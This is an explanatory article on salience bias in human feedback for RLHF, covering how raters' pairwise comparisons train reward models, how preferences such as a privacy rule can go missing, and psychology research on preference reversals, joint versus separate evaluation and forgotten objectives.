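# Salience bias in human feedback and the preferences raters forget to express

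## What does it mean for a rater to leave a preference out?

Salience bias in human feedback is a possible flaw in how developers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Chatbots and similar systems learn part of their behaviour from raters, people who judge their outputs. A rater can only weigh the attributes of an output that come to mind, such as its accuracy, warmth or respect for privacy. Which ones come to mind depends on their salience, which is how strongly they draw attention at the time, regardless of their importance. Raters show salience bias when an attribute's salience leads them to give it more or less weight than they would on reflection. In the extreme case, called an omitted preference, a rater holds a preference that leaves no trace in the feedback, or a trace too weak for the system to learn from.

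### How judgements become training

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. This makes it good at continuing documents but bad at answering questions, so developers train it further. One of the main techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) details the procedure OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models, which the researcher Nathan Lambert treats as the canonical recipe in his textbook, the RLHF Book.

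Most of the feedback consists of pairwise comparisons, judgements of which of two outputs for the same request is better. The InstructGPT raters, about 40 contractors, ranked between four and nine outputs per request; a ranking of nine breaks down into 36 pairs. Other developers show two outputs at a time. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes scales, some of which allow ties, on which raters also mark how much better one output is, though developers commonly reduce the answer to a plain choice before training. Comparisons are popular because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. But the preferred output is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

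This step records little of the rater's thinking. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain the request, the candidate outputs, and a label for the winner. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that such labels omit the reason for the choice, its strength, and any preference that the pair of outputs did not prompt.

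Developers then use the choices to fit a reward model, which gives any output a score. In InstructGPT this was itself a language model, altered so that it produces a single number in place of text. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of outputs A and B, and exp is the exponential function. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. Equal scores give even odds. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, a three-point lead 95%, and a three-point deficit 5%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which fitted scores to people's choices between short video clips, compares this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In *Lecture 2*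 of a course on the subject, Lambert derives the formula from the simpler idea that each output has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the pair's total strength. Writing each strength as exp(r) gives the formula above, which Lambert calls "a useful approximation".

Fitting means adjusting the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen output leads by three points and 3.05 when it trails by three. The penalty depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves. The fit is also far from perfect. Their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the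 time, and in a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training group about 70% of the time.

Raters take no part in the reinforcement learning stage. The system answers new requests (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm changes the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty is subtracted when the system drifts from the model it started as. If an attribute of the answers doesn't affect the reward model's scores, only this penalty keeps the system's behaviour on that attribute close to the starting model's.

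Developers train the starting model on demonstrations, which are examples of the desired behaviour that a person writes or performs. Before any comparisons, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that its contractors had written for about 13,000 requests. Lambert reports that strong language models now write most such examples, though people still supply them for unfamiliar work in fields such as healthcare and law.

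RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also use verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether, say, a mathematical answer is correct, and AI judges, which are language models that rate outputs in place of people. Human comparisons are still in use, however. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes workers who help improve its models through "preference selection". The company also trains towards a written constitution, so its models can learn constraints from sources other than comparisons. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether feedback reflects genuine preferences, grants that human feedback may matter less in future, but notes that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on it.

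### A customer's complaint

Suppose a company wants a system to draft replies to complaints. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and raters compare two drafts. One apologises warmly but doesn't explain how to claim the refund. The other explains every step but sounds like a form letter. The raters weigh warmth against completeness and choose. They also believe that a reply must never disclose another customer's details, but neither draft does this and nobody mentions the rule.

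The rule about other customers is a background constraint, meaning a requirement that people take for granted and would endorse if asked, but do not state. Contracts depend on many such constraints. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, to arrive next Tuesday, for $200. The order does not mention what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten, but the parties do not intend delivery in the first case or payment in the second. Law and custom supply these implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have the same gaps, since they may match what people value in the circumstances the designer considered but fail in others. They consider these gaps routine and largely unavoidable.

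When developers learn the reward from raters, it depends less on the designer's foresight and more on the raters' attention and the selection of drafts. A reward model has one advantage over a bare contract, because it starts as a language model whose training text included a good deal about privacy. But the kettle comparison doesn't show how much the privacy rule should count.

We need a standard to compare the feedback with before we can say that the rule has gone missing. The natural standard is considered preference, what a person would prefer after attending to everything they regard as relevant. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses a similar concept, "deliberative reward", which is the evaluation a rater would give after processing all the relevant information. But Xing ties it to the developer's intended criterion, which may not be the rater's own.

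### Three ways for the rule to go missing

In the kettle example, both drafts respect privacy, so privacy gives no reason to pick either, and a rater who thought hard about it would choose the same draft as one who never did. No rater has shown any bias; the problem is the choice of pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, a reward model may pick up coarse preferences about format or refusal and miss subtle truthfulness. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores can be meaningfully compared only between outputs, or features of outputs, that are connected by similar comparisons in training. If no pair sets a discreet reply against an indiscreet one, the training data don't determine their relative scores.

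Now suppose another draft reassures the customer that Mrs Okafor of 12 Mill Lane had the same fault and got her money back within a week. The draft is warm and complete, and a rater on the fortieth reply of the afternoon skims past the name. This time the drafts differ and the rater does not notice. Xing describes such cases with a modified Bradley-Terry model, in which the log odds of a choice (the quantity that the standard model equates with the difference in scores) are

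η + β × Δ

where Δ is the difference in deliberative reward, β is the attention that the difference receives, and η is a push from habit, order or salience. With β near zero, even a very large difference barely moves the choice. Leaving η aside, a difference of 4 points at an attention of 0.05 produces the same 55–45 split as a difference of 0.2 at an attention of 1. Xing calls the former comparison hard because hidden and the latter hard because close. The standard model treats both as near ties. The equation is a simplification that a theory of costly attention motivates but does not strictly imply, though the ambiguity it exposes does not depend on the details.

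A rater may also notice Mrs Okafor's name and see it as a blemish, but give it too little weight and choose the draft anyway because the apology is so good. In Xing's equation, the push η towards warmth outweighs the part of the difference that attention lets through. If that push is steady, like a general taste for familiar formats or short answers, Bradley-Terry scores can absorb it without visible misfit, and the ranking is wrong for every pair in which the push is larger than that part of the difference. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert makes a similar complaint about the single score, which combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with whatever the framing of the comparison nudged the rater towards.

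Underweighting is the hardest of these to establish. A rater who still prefers the warm draft after thinking it over ranks privacy lower than the company does, but hasn't left a preference out. A label may also give harm little weight because of the rater's instructions rather than the rater's own views. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when collecting training data, then asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

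### Missing facts and missing preferences

Some raters choose a draft that breaches privacy because nothing on the screen identifies the breach. The line "order 4471 had the same fault" is harmless if the order was the customer's own but discloses private information if it was a neighbour's, and raters can't tell which without the company's records. These raters care about the rule but lack the facts to apply it. InstructGPT's raters had a similar difficulty because they had not written the users' requests, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater could misread what the user intended. Early in the project, they also had raters mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output.

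The line between missing facts and inattention is blurry. If the order history is one click away, a rater who does not click has arguably been inattentive. Xing's β covers both situations because it represents how hard the evidence is to find. A workable test is whether the rater only needs someone to point out the relevant words on the page, or needs information that is not there.

Other raters have no preference on the point but must still answer, and survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues found one rater in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, who scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a rater had scored identical material at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences that the rater had constructed on the spot from whatever stood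 out. All 44 cases were already inconsistent, so the proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. A consistency check would also miss an omitted preference, because a rater who overlooks privacy every time is consistent.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

These cases can look alike in the data because each can appear as a choice, or an even split of choices, with no sign of the privacy rule. Talking with the rater afterwards would help distinguish them.

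| What happened | What the rater says about the privacy rule | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The drafts did not differ on it | "Of course, but both drafts were fine" | Include a draft that breaks the rule, or collect the rule separately |
| The rater did not notice the difference | "I missed that", and changes the choice | Direct attention to it, or allow more time |
| The rater noticed and underweighted it | "I saw it and should have counted it for more" | Judge privacy separately from warmth |
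| The rater lacked the facts | "I had no way of knowing" | Supply the records, or use an expert |
| The rater had no such preference | "I don't mind", or a different answer each week | Exclude the label or give it less weight |

Using the wrong remedy wastes effort. If every draft in a pair is discreet, extra time won't help, and somebody has to produce an indiscreet one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends adversarial prompts and repeated rounds of data collection for systems that start to produce unusual outputs. If raters overlook a breach that is already in a draft, they need more time rather than new drafts. Xing argues that choosing pairs more cleverly doesn't change how much attention raters pay and can't substitute for it. A checklist can raise attention, but only to what its designers thought of. The evaluation form used by InstructGPT's raters had items on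 invented facts, violence, sexual content and harmful advice, among other things, but none on other people's private details.

Highlighting a name adds little for a rater who has already seen it. That rater needs a procedure that keeps a good apology from outweighing a breach. Where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests specific guidelines and labels for individual rules. For fluent but wrong answers, it recommends fact-checking and expert raters, which help when raters lack facts but would be an expensive way to correct a lapse of attention.

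Further questioning can do harm when raters have no opinion to report, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues recount from the survey literature that people asked for an opinion they don't have often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A developer who pressed such raters about privacy might well record a firm rule that none of them had held.

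## How does comparing two options change what people care about?

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have found that people often build a preference when someone asks for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. Survey respondents who invent an opinion on request are an extreme case of this. The format of the question affects which considerations come to mind. Pairwise comparison has known effects on what people weigh, some of them helpful.

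### Choosing, pricing and matching

The best-known early evidence concerns gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported it in 1971, then repeated the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes a typical pair of bets from the casino, where a chip was worth 25 cents:

- The safe bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
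- The long shot had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Players first chose one of them, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often but set a higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safe bet, 87% wanted more money for the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, because the same person ranks the same options differently when the question changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic could turn people who persisted in the pattern into "money pumps", who repeatedly handed over money without playing a bet.

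Economists were sceptical. In 1979, Grether and Plott set out to discredit the finding and designed their experiments around thirteen objections, including that psychologists had run the original experiments, but the reversals remained. Others tried to eliminate them by raising the stakes, with little success. Two teams eliminated the reversals in the 1990s, in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

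Attention seems to explain part of the effect. A selling price is an amount of money, so people who set one tend to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky replaced some cash prizes with non-cash ones, such as a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Schkade and Johnson used software that recorded how long people looked at each piece of information. People whose answers reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while people whose answers agreed showed little difference. Slovic warns against concluding that prices are biased and choices show what people really want. The experiments show that the two methods disagree, but give no reason to trust one over the other. Researchers also disagree about whether people had a preference before they were asked for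 one.

Asking people to choose between two options can change how much they seem to care about each feature. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), compared choosing with matching, a task in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally attractive. In one problem, a road safety programme saved more lives than its rival but cost more for each life saved. When respondents chose between the programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other respondents saw the same problem with one number missing, and the number they filled in implied a preference. For example, the programme that saved more lives cost $55 million, so a respondent who filled in a lower cost presumably thought $55 million was too much. By this kind of inference, only 4% favoured that programme.

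This is the prominence effect, in which the most important attribute counts for more in a choice than in matching. One explanation is that people can easily choose and justify the option that does best on that attribute, whereas matching forces them to work out a trade-off. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that judgements of how strongly people prefer one option resemble choices in this respect, and that rating scales fall between choice and matching.

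Prominence here means importance, not salience. If raters regard privacy as the most important attribute of a reply, they may give it more weight when forced to choose between two drafts than when asked to trade it off against warmth. But that helps only if the drafts differ on privacy and the raters notice the difference.

Having to justify a choice can also lead people to favour attributes that sound respectable. In an experiment by Irwin, Slovic and others, 41% of respondents chose cleaner air over an upgraded computer but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic suggests that people need reasons when they choose, and that the reasons for clean air are nobler.

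### One at a time or side by side

Pricing and choosing are different tasks, so a preference reversal between them could come from the type of answer required. The psychologist Christopher Hsee kept the type of answer the same and varied only whether people saw the options together. People judged the options side by side in joint evaluation, while in separate evaluation each person judged only one.

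Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors looking for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, repeated the design with servings of ice cream and sets of dinnerware. The table gives the average price people were willing to pay.

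| Option | Judged alone | Judged side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| Dictionary, 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |
| 7 oz of ice cream in a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| Dinnerware, 24 intact pieces | $32.69 | $29.70 |
| Dinnerware, 31 intact pieces and 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |

The ranking flips in each case. The gap between the dictionaries when each was judged alone could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal as a whole was highly significant.

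The dinnerware result is stranger than the dictionary result because it involves no obvious trade-off. The larger set contained everything in the smaller one, plus six intact cups, an intact saucer and some broken pieces that the buyer could throw away. But students who saw only the larger set offered $9.44 less than students who saw only the smaller one. Hsee notes that nobody knowingly preferred the worse set, since these students did not know the other set existed.

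Hsee explains these results by evaluability, which is how easily a person can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. Most students have no idea whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People who see only one dictionary therefore rely on the cover, while people who see both can tell that one has twice as many entries. For the dinnerware, the attribute that is easy to judge is whether the set is complete, and for the ice cream it is whether the cup overflows.

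An attribute's evaluability depends on what the person knows about it. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from a foreign country on a scale from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score on an unfamiliar exam, between 1,100 and 1,400. Students who knew nothing else about the exam gave average ratings of 5.13 for the lowest score and 5.84 for the highest, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best gave average ratings of 3.04 and 8.30 for those scores.

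If evaluability causes the reversals, making the hard attribute easier to evaluate should remove them. Hsee tested this with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, where lower is better. The other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. Students who saw one player alone offered $212 for the 5-disc player and $256 for the 20-disc player, but students who saw both offered more for the 5-disc player, $228 to $204. Hsee then told other students that ratings on the market ran from 0.002% to 0.012%. They offered more for the 5-disc player whether they saw the players alone ($222 to $177) or side by side ($222 to $186).

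The students who ignored the distortion rating could see it, so the problem was a missing fact about other players on the market rather than inattention. Either a comparison or a sentence of background could supply that fact.

### What a second option adds

Pairwise comparison therefore has an advantage for attributes that raters care about but cannot judge from a single option. A reply that explains a refund in three steps looks complete until another reply lists five. A rater who saw only the shorter reply might have rated it highly and so appeared not to care about completeness. In another of Hsee's experiments, students set salaries for two programmers. One had good grades and had written 10 programs in the relevant language, while the other had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate offered more to the programmer with good grades, but those who saw both offered more to the experienced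 one, presumably because 70 programs means little without another number to compare it with.

But seeing a second option helps people judge hard attributes more than easy ones, so easy attributes lose relative influence. Many of the easy attributes in these studies are yes-or-no matters, some of them moral. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Lowenthal in which one political candidate would create 5,000 jobs but had a conviction for a minor crime, while another would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People who rated the candidates separately favoured the one with the clean record, while people who saw both voted for the one who would create 5,000 jobs.

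Bazerman, Loewenstein and White found the same pattern in a study of a dispute between neighbours. One settlement gave $600 to the participant and $800 to the neighbour, and another gave each of them $500. When participants compared the settlements side by side, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal one the higher rating. Hsee and colleagues reason that people can recognise unequal treatment immediately but need a comparison to judge whether $500 is a good settlement.

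Background constraints are often easy to judge without a comparison, like the clean record and unlike the number of jobs. A reader who sees only the draft that names Mrs Okafor can still object to the disclosure. A rater who sees two drafts also learns which gives fuller instructions, and may therefore give the disclosure relatively less weight. This is an extrapolation from job totals and cash settlements, and it assumes that the reader notices the name. If it is right, seeing drafts side by side would help raters judge completeness but lead them to give somewhat less weight to simple rules.

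### Which judgement to trust

Hsee argues that the choice between joint and separate evaluation depends on the purpose. Joint evaluation is usually better for finding the option with the higher objective quality, because it makes differences visible. Separate evaluation is often better for predicting how people will experience an option, because they usually experience it alone. Hsee gives the example of a novelist who asks a critic to read two versions of a book and recommend one. Even a critic with exactly the same taste as the public might recommend the version readers would enjoy less, because the critic compares both versions and readers see only one. A customer with a broken kettle is in the same position as those readers, since they get only one reply.

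Hsee and Zhang (2004) developed this into a theory of distinction bias. They argue that people who view two options together overestimate how much a difference in quantity will matter when they live with only one. They suggest that someone might choose a tedious job at $70,000 over an interesting one at $60,000, even if the interesting job would make them happier. The risk for AI feedback is that raters choose between answers based on a small difference in length or polish that no user would notice in a single answer.

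In *On preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) concludes that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable. Joint evaluation can give too much weight to characteristics that hardly affect people's experience, and a particular contrast can distort judgement. Sunstein thinks that judging an option against the whole range of alternatives would often be better but is often not feasible.

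Vonasch, Hung and colleagues repeated three of the 1998 studies with 403 participants in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023). In one of the original studies, people thought a friend who gave a $45 scarf was more generous than one who gave a $55 coat, because the scarf was expensive for a scarf and the coat was cheap for a coat. The preference for less in separate evaluation replicated in all three studies. Measured in standard deviations, the effect was larger than the original for the gifts (0.99 against 0.70), smaller for the dinnerware (0.76 against 0.97) and much smaller for the ice cream (0.32 against 0.74).

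The side-by-side results were weaker. People still offered more for the larger ice cream, but the advantage of the larger dinnerware set was only 0.09, with a margin of error that included zero. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk on this replication, treats the result as a puzzle because a side-by-side preference for more had seemed obvious. Perhaps some people dislike broken crockery even after they have counted the good pieces. The dinnerware results are now good evidence that people can favour less when they judge options separately, but they give little support to the idea that comparison corrects this. Parrish and Sandgren (2023) found that children aged three to nine sometimes preferred the smaller set even when they saw both.

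Distinction bias has mixed support. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original experiments with 824 online participants. In one, people imagined selling various numbers of copies of a book. Those who saw several sales figures together overestimated the difference in happiness between selling 80 and 160 copies, and between 160 and 240, as the theory predicts. They did not overestimate the difference between selling none and 80. The theory predicts this too, because no sales and some sales differ in kind. The other experiment, in which people copied out lists of positive or negative words, did not replicate consistently. *Distinction Bias*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, records no other attempt.

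### What the options share, and which question comes first

So far the attributes at issue have differed between the options. What happens to attributes that the options share? Tversky's 1977 theory of similarity treats each object as a set of features. If A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b, their similarity is

s(a, b) = θ × f(A and B) − α × f(A only) − β × f(B only)

where f measures how much a set of features stands out, and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features make the objects more alike and distinctive features make them less alike. If α is larger than β, the distinctive features of a count for more, so it matters which object people start from.

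Houston, Sherman and Baker applied this idea to preferences in 1989. In their account, people who compare two options cancel the features that both have, then concentrate on what is unique to the option they start from. When options appear one after the other, people usually start from the second and compare it with their memory of the first, so the order can change the choice. People lean towards the first option when the two have the same good points but different faults, because the second's faults stand out, and towards the second when the two have the same faults but different good points. In *Reasons for the Referent*, Hodges found that these order effects shrank when participants listed reasons before rating student government candidates and college courses.

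Cancelling what two options share is a sensible shortcut for choosing between them, and the Bradley-Terry model does the same because it uses only the difference between their scores. This causes problems when someone uses the choice for another purpose. Suppose both drafts name Mrs Okafor. The rater ignores the shared breach and picks the warmer draft, so the label records a preference for a reply that the company should never send.

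Cancellation also depends on the task. In two experiments on product evaluation, it was weaker when participants had no instructions to compare the products as they read about them, and it faded over time as the shared features regained influence. A rater who ignored a shared breach during the comparison might therefore object to it the next day, though the experiments did not test this.

Query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed in 2007, concerns the order of thoughts rather than the order of options. It holds that people work out what something is worth by asking themselves questions one at a time. Early questions produce more and richer answers, partly because people have limited capacity and partly because the early answers interfere with later ones.

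Johnson and colleagues used the theory to explain why sellers tend to ask more for an object than buyers will pay. They argued that sellers first ask why they should keep the object, while buyers first ask why they should keep their money. To test this, they had people list their thoughts and scored the order from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every thought in the object's favour came before any thought against it. Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When instructions made people consider the questions in the opposite order, the gap between selling and buying prices shrank or vanished. This is stronger evidence than the listed thoughts, because changing the order changed the prices.

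A rater who begins by asking which draft is more helpful may have little attention left to ask whether either draft breaks a rule. The experiments on buyers and sellers suggest that reordering the items on an evaluation form can change judgements, though they did not cover questions that never occur to anyone.

### Does a wide range raise or lower an attribute's weight?

Xing's modified Bradley-Terry model multiplies each difference between two outputs by the attention it receives. Economists have suggested several conflicting rules for how the available options determine that attention.

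In *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, Kőszegi and Szeidl (2013) propose that people focus on attributes that vary widely. Write u_k(x) for the value of option x on attribute k, and Δ_k for the gap between the best and worst values of that attribute among the options. A person with no bias would add up the values. The model instead assumes that people maximise

Σ g(Δ_k) × u_k(x)

where the sum runs over the attributes and g rises with the range. Here is a small case with two drafts of a reply, and later a third. The numbers are invented, and a point on any attribute is worth the same on reflection.

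| Attribute | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Discretion | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 27 | 17 |

Suppose first that the rater sees only A and B, and that B wins by one point on the rater's considered preferences. The simplest focusing rule, g(Δ) = Δ, weights each attribute by the range of its scores across the options. The range is 5 for warmth and 2 for each of the other three attributes, so A scores 5 × 8 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 76 and B scores 5 × 3 + 2 × 6 + 2 × 8 + 2 × 10 = 63. The rater picks A because its advantage is concentrated in one attribute, while B's is spread across three. Kőszegi and Szeidl call this a bias towards concentration. It can reverse a choice between two options only when they have at least three attributes. With two attributes, the larger advantage also gets the larger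 weight, so the rater still picks the option that wins on considered preferences.

Adding draft C, which gives away another customer's details, widens the range of discretion from 2 to 10 and leaves the other ranges unchanged. A now scores 140, B 143 and C 49. Nobody would choose C, but its presence makes discretion matter enough for B to beat A.

In *A Model of Relative Thinking*, Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2021) use the same definition of range but reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that a given difference looks smaller when the range around it is wide, much as $10 seems trivial among prices that vary by hundreds. The weight falls as the range grows, but slowly enough that a larger gap still counts for more in total. A weight of 1/√Δ meets these conditions. With two drafts, A's advantage on warmth is worth 5/√5, or about 2.2, and B's three advantages are worth 2/√2 each,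 or about 4.2 together, so B wins comfortably. If C joins them, B's two-point advantage on discretion shrinks from 1.4 to 0.6. The table shows B's lead over A under each rule. The units differ between rows, so only the signs and the changes within a row are meaningful.

| Rule | A and B only | With C added |
|---|---|---|
| Considered preference | +1 | +1 |
| Focusing | −13 | +3 |
| Relative thinking | +2.0 | +1.2 |

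Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013) take another approach in *Salience and Consumer Choice*. They propose that an option's attribute stands out when its value is far from the average across the options, relative to the size of those values. One formula they use is |a − ā|/(a + ā), where a is the attribute's value for that option and ā is the average. People give extra weight to the attribute that stands out most. A $10 difference between two wines stands out more in a shop where they cost $10 and $20 than in a restaurant where they cost $50 and $60.

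In salience theory, as in the focusing model, warmth stands out most when drafts A and B are compared alone. A is two points behind B on both completeness and discretion, which the focusing model treats alike but salience theory does not. The salience of A's completeness is 1/9, or 0.11, but the salience of its discretion is only 1/17, or 0.06, because both drafts score high on discretion and a two-point gap is proportionally smaller there. If raters respond this way, they would be least likely to notice a minor lapse on a rule that every output nearly satisfies. Adding C raises the salience of A's discretion to 0.14, so here salience theory agrees with the focusing model rather than with relative thinking.

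In relative thinking, a given difference in an attribute looks smaller when the options span a wider range of that attribute. Experiments with decoys, which are inferior options added to a set to change the choice between the others, give mixed evidence for this effect. Huber, Payne and Puto suggested in 1982 that decoys work by widening the range. Huber and Puto questioned this a year later, because the size of the range a decoy created seemed to make little difference to how often people switched. In 1992 Simonson and Tversky treated the evidence as a rejection of the idea. But a 1995 meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee suggested that range effects do occur, and Soltani, De Martino and Camerer found them again in 2012.

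Focusing and relative thinking could also each describe a different stage of a judgement. A flagrant disclosure might remind raters of privacy and also make a smaller disclosure look harmless by comparison. Raters who had overlooked the privacy rule would then become stricter, while those who already had it in mind would become more lenient.

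## How many of their own aims do people forget, and did they hold them all along?

The experiments on comparison mostly changed how much weight people gave to attributes they could see. A preference can also be left out before any weighing, because the person never thinks of it. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how often this happens in decisions that matter to people.

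### Listing objectives, then recognising them

Their first study involved 84 MBA students. The students imagined they had not yet picked a business school and wrote down every objective relevant to the choice. They then read a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as "availability of electives" and "geographic location", and ticked those that mattered to them. Next they compared the two lists and marked each ticked item that matched something they had written. A ticked item without a mark was an objective the student accepted but had not come up with. Finally, they ranked their ten most important objectives.

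Sixty-two students completed the task correctly. On average they ticked 13.6 items, of which 6.0 matched their own list and 7.6 did not. Two further studies gave similar results.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Business school, already chosen | Business school, already chosen | Summer internship, still open |
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Items on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
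| Ticked, and on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Ticked, but not on the student's own list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Students who missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | not measured |
| Students who missed their most important objective | 10% | 35% | not measured |

Students were less likely to miss an objective if it was important to them, but they still missed many important ones. In Study 1, objectives they had failed to list made up 56% of all the objectives they ticked, about 40% of their top tens and 28% of their top fives. These students ranked their objectives straight after learning which ones they had missed, so they may have favoured the ones they had listed to look competent. In Study 2, the two steps were about a week apart, and far more students had missed their most important objective. The delay may not fully explain the difference, since the students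 in Study 2 were also a different group, on a weekend programme for executives.

Benjamin Franklin observed in 1772 that the reasons for and against a hard choice are never all in mind at once, which is an argument for returning to the question over several days. In Study 3, students looking for an internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people. They still left out more than half of the objectives they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 on average and the ones they had listed 7.4.

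Bond and colleagues also considered whether the students had made too little effort. They reasoned that lazy students would list few objectives and then recognise many, but the two numbers had a slightly positive correlation (0.18) that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against laziness, because some students probably have more objectives than others, or tick more freely, and that alone would push the correlation up and could hide an effect of effort. Two other results are stronger evidence. Most students in Study 1 listed some objectives outside their own top ten, so they had not stopped at the obvious ones, and a week of preparation in Study 3 made little difference.

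The exact proportion depends on how finely the master list divides aims. The internship list had separate items for enhancing a résumé, becoming more attractive to employers and working at a well-known company. A student who had written "looks good on my CV" could match it to all three, but a student who matched it to only one would appear to have forgotten the other two. Bond and colleagues think the errors mostly made forgetting look less common than it was, because students matched generously. One student treated "provides an enjoyable environment" as equivalent to "helps me make good networking contacts".

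Keeney had seen something similar in 1995 while advising Seagate Software, which the disc-drive maker Seagate was forming from about a dozen firms it had bought. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about customers, shareholders and other groups to jog their memories, and let them revise their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. The managers then agreed as a group that the full list represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence of forgetting than the student studies, because nobody asked each executive separately which objectives they held. Someone who ran sales, for example, may never have needed an opinion on software standards.

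None of this work measures how often people leave out background constraints. The internship list covers what makes one internship better than another. It has no item like "does not require me to break the law", though presumably every student would insist on that. Bond and colleagues compiled the list from the students' answers and their own discussions, so it could omit a requirement that everybody took for granted.

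### Things missing from the page

A master list can help because people often fail to notice what is missing from a page, a tendency psychologists call omission neglect. According to *Omission Neglect in Consumer Psychology*, omissions are rarely salient, and the information present can keep people from thinking about what is absent. People also often miss omissions when they judge one option alone, as in separate evaluation.

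The classic demonstration used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment, which the three first published in 1978. Students looked at a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, and estimated how many failures out of 100 each branch caused. The full tree had six branches, including battery and fuel problems, plus a category for all other problems. Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Those causes belonged under "all other problems", so that category's share should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it only doubled. The students attributed much of the rest to the branches they could see.

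Expertise gives limited protection. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they too failed to adjust completely.

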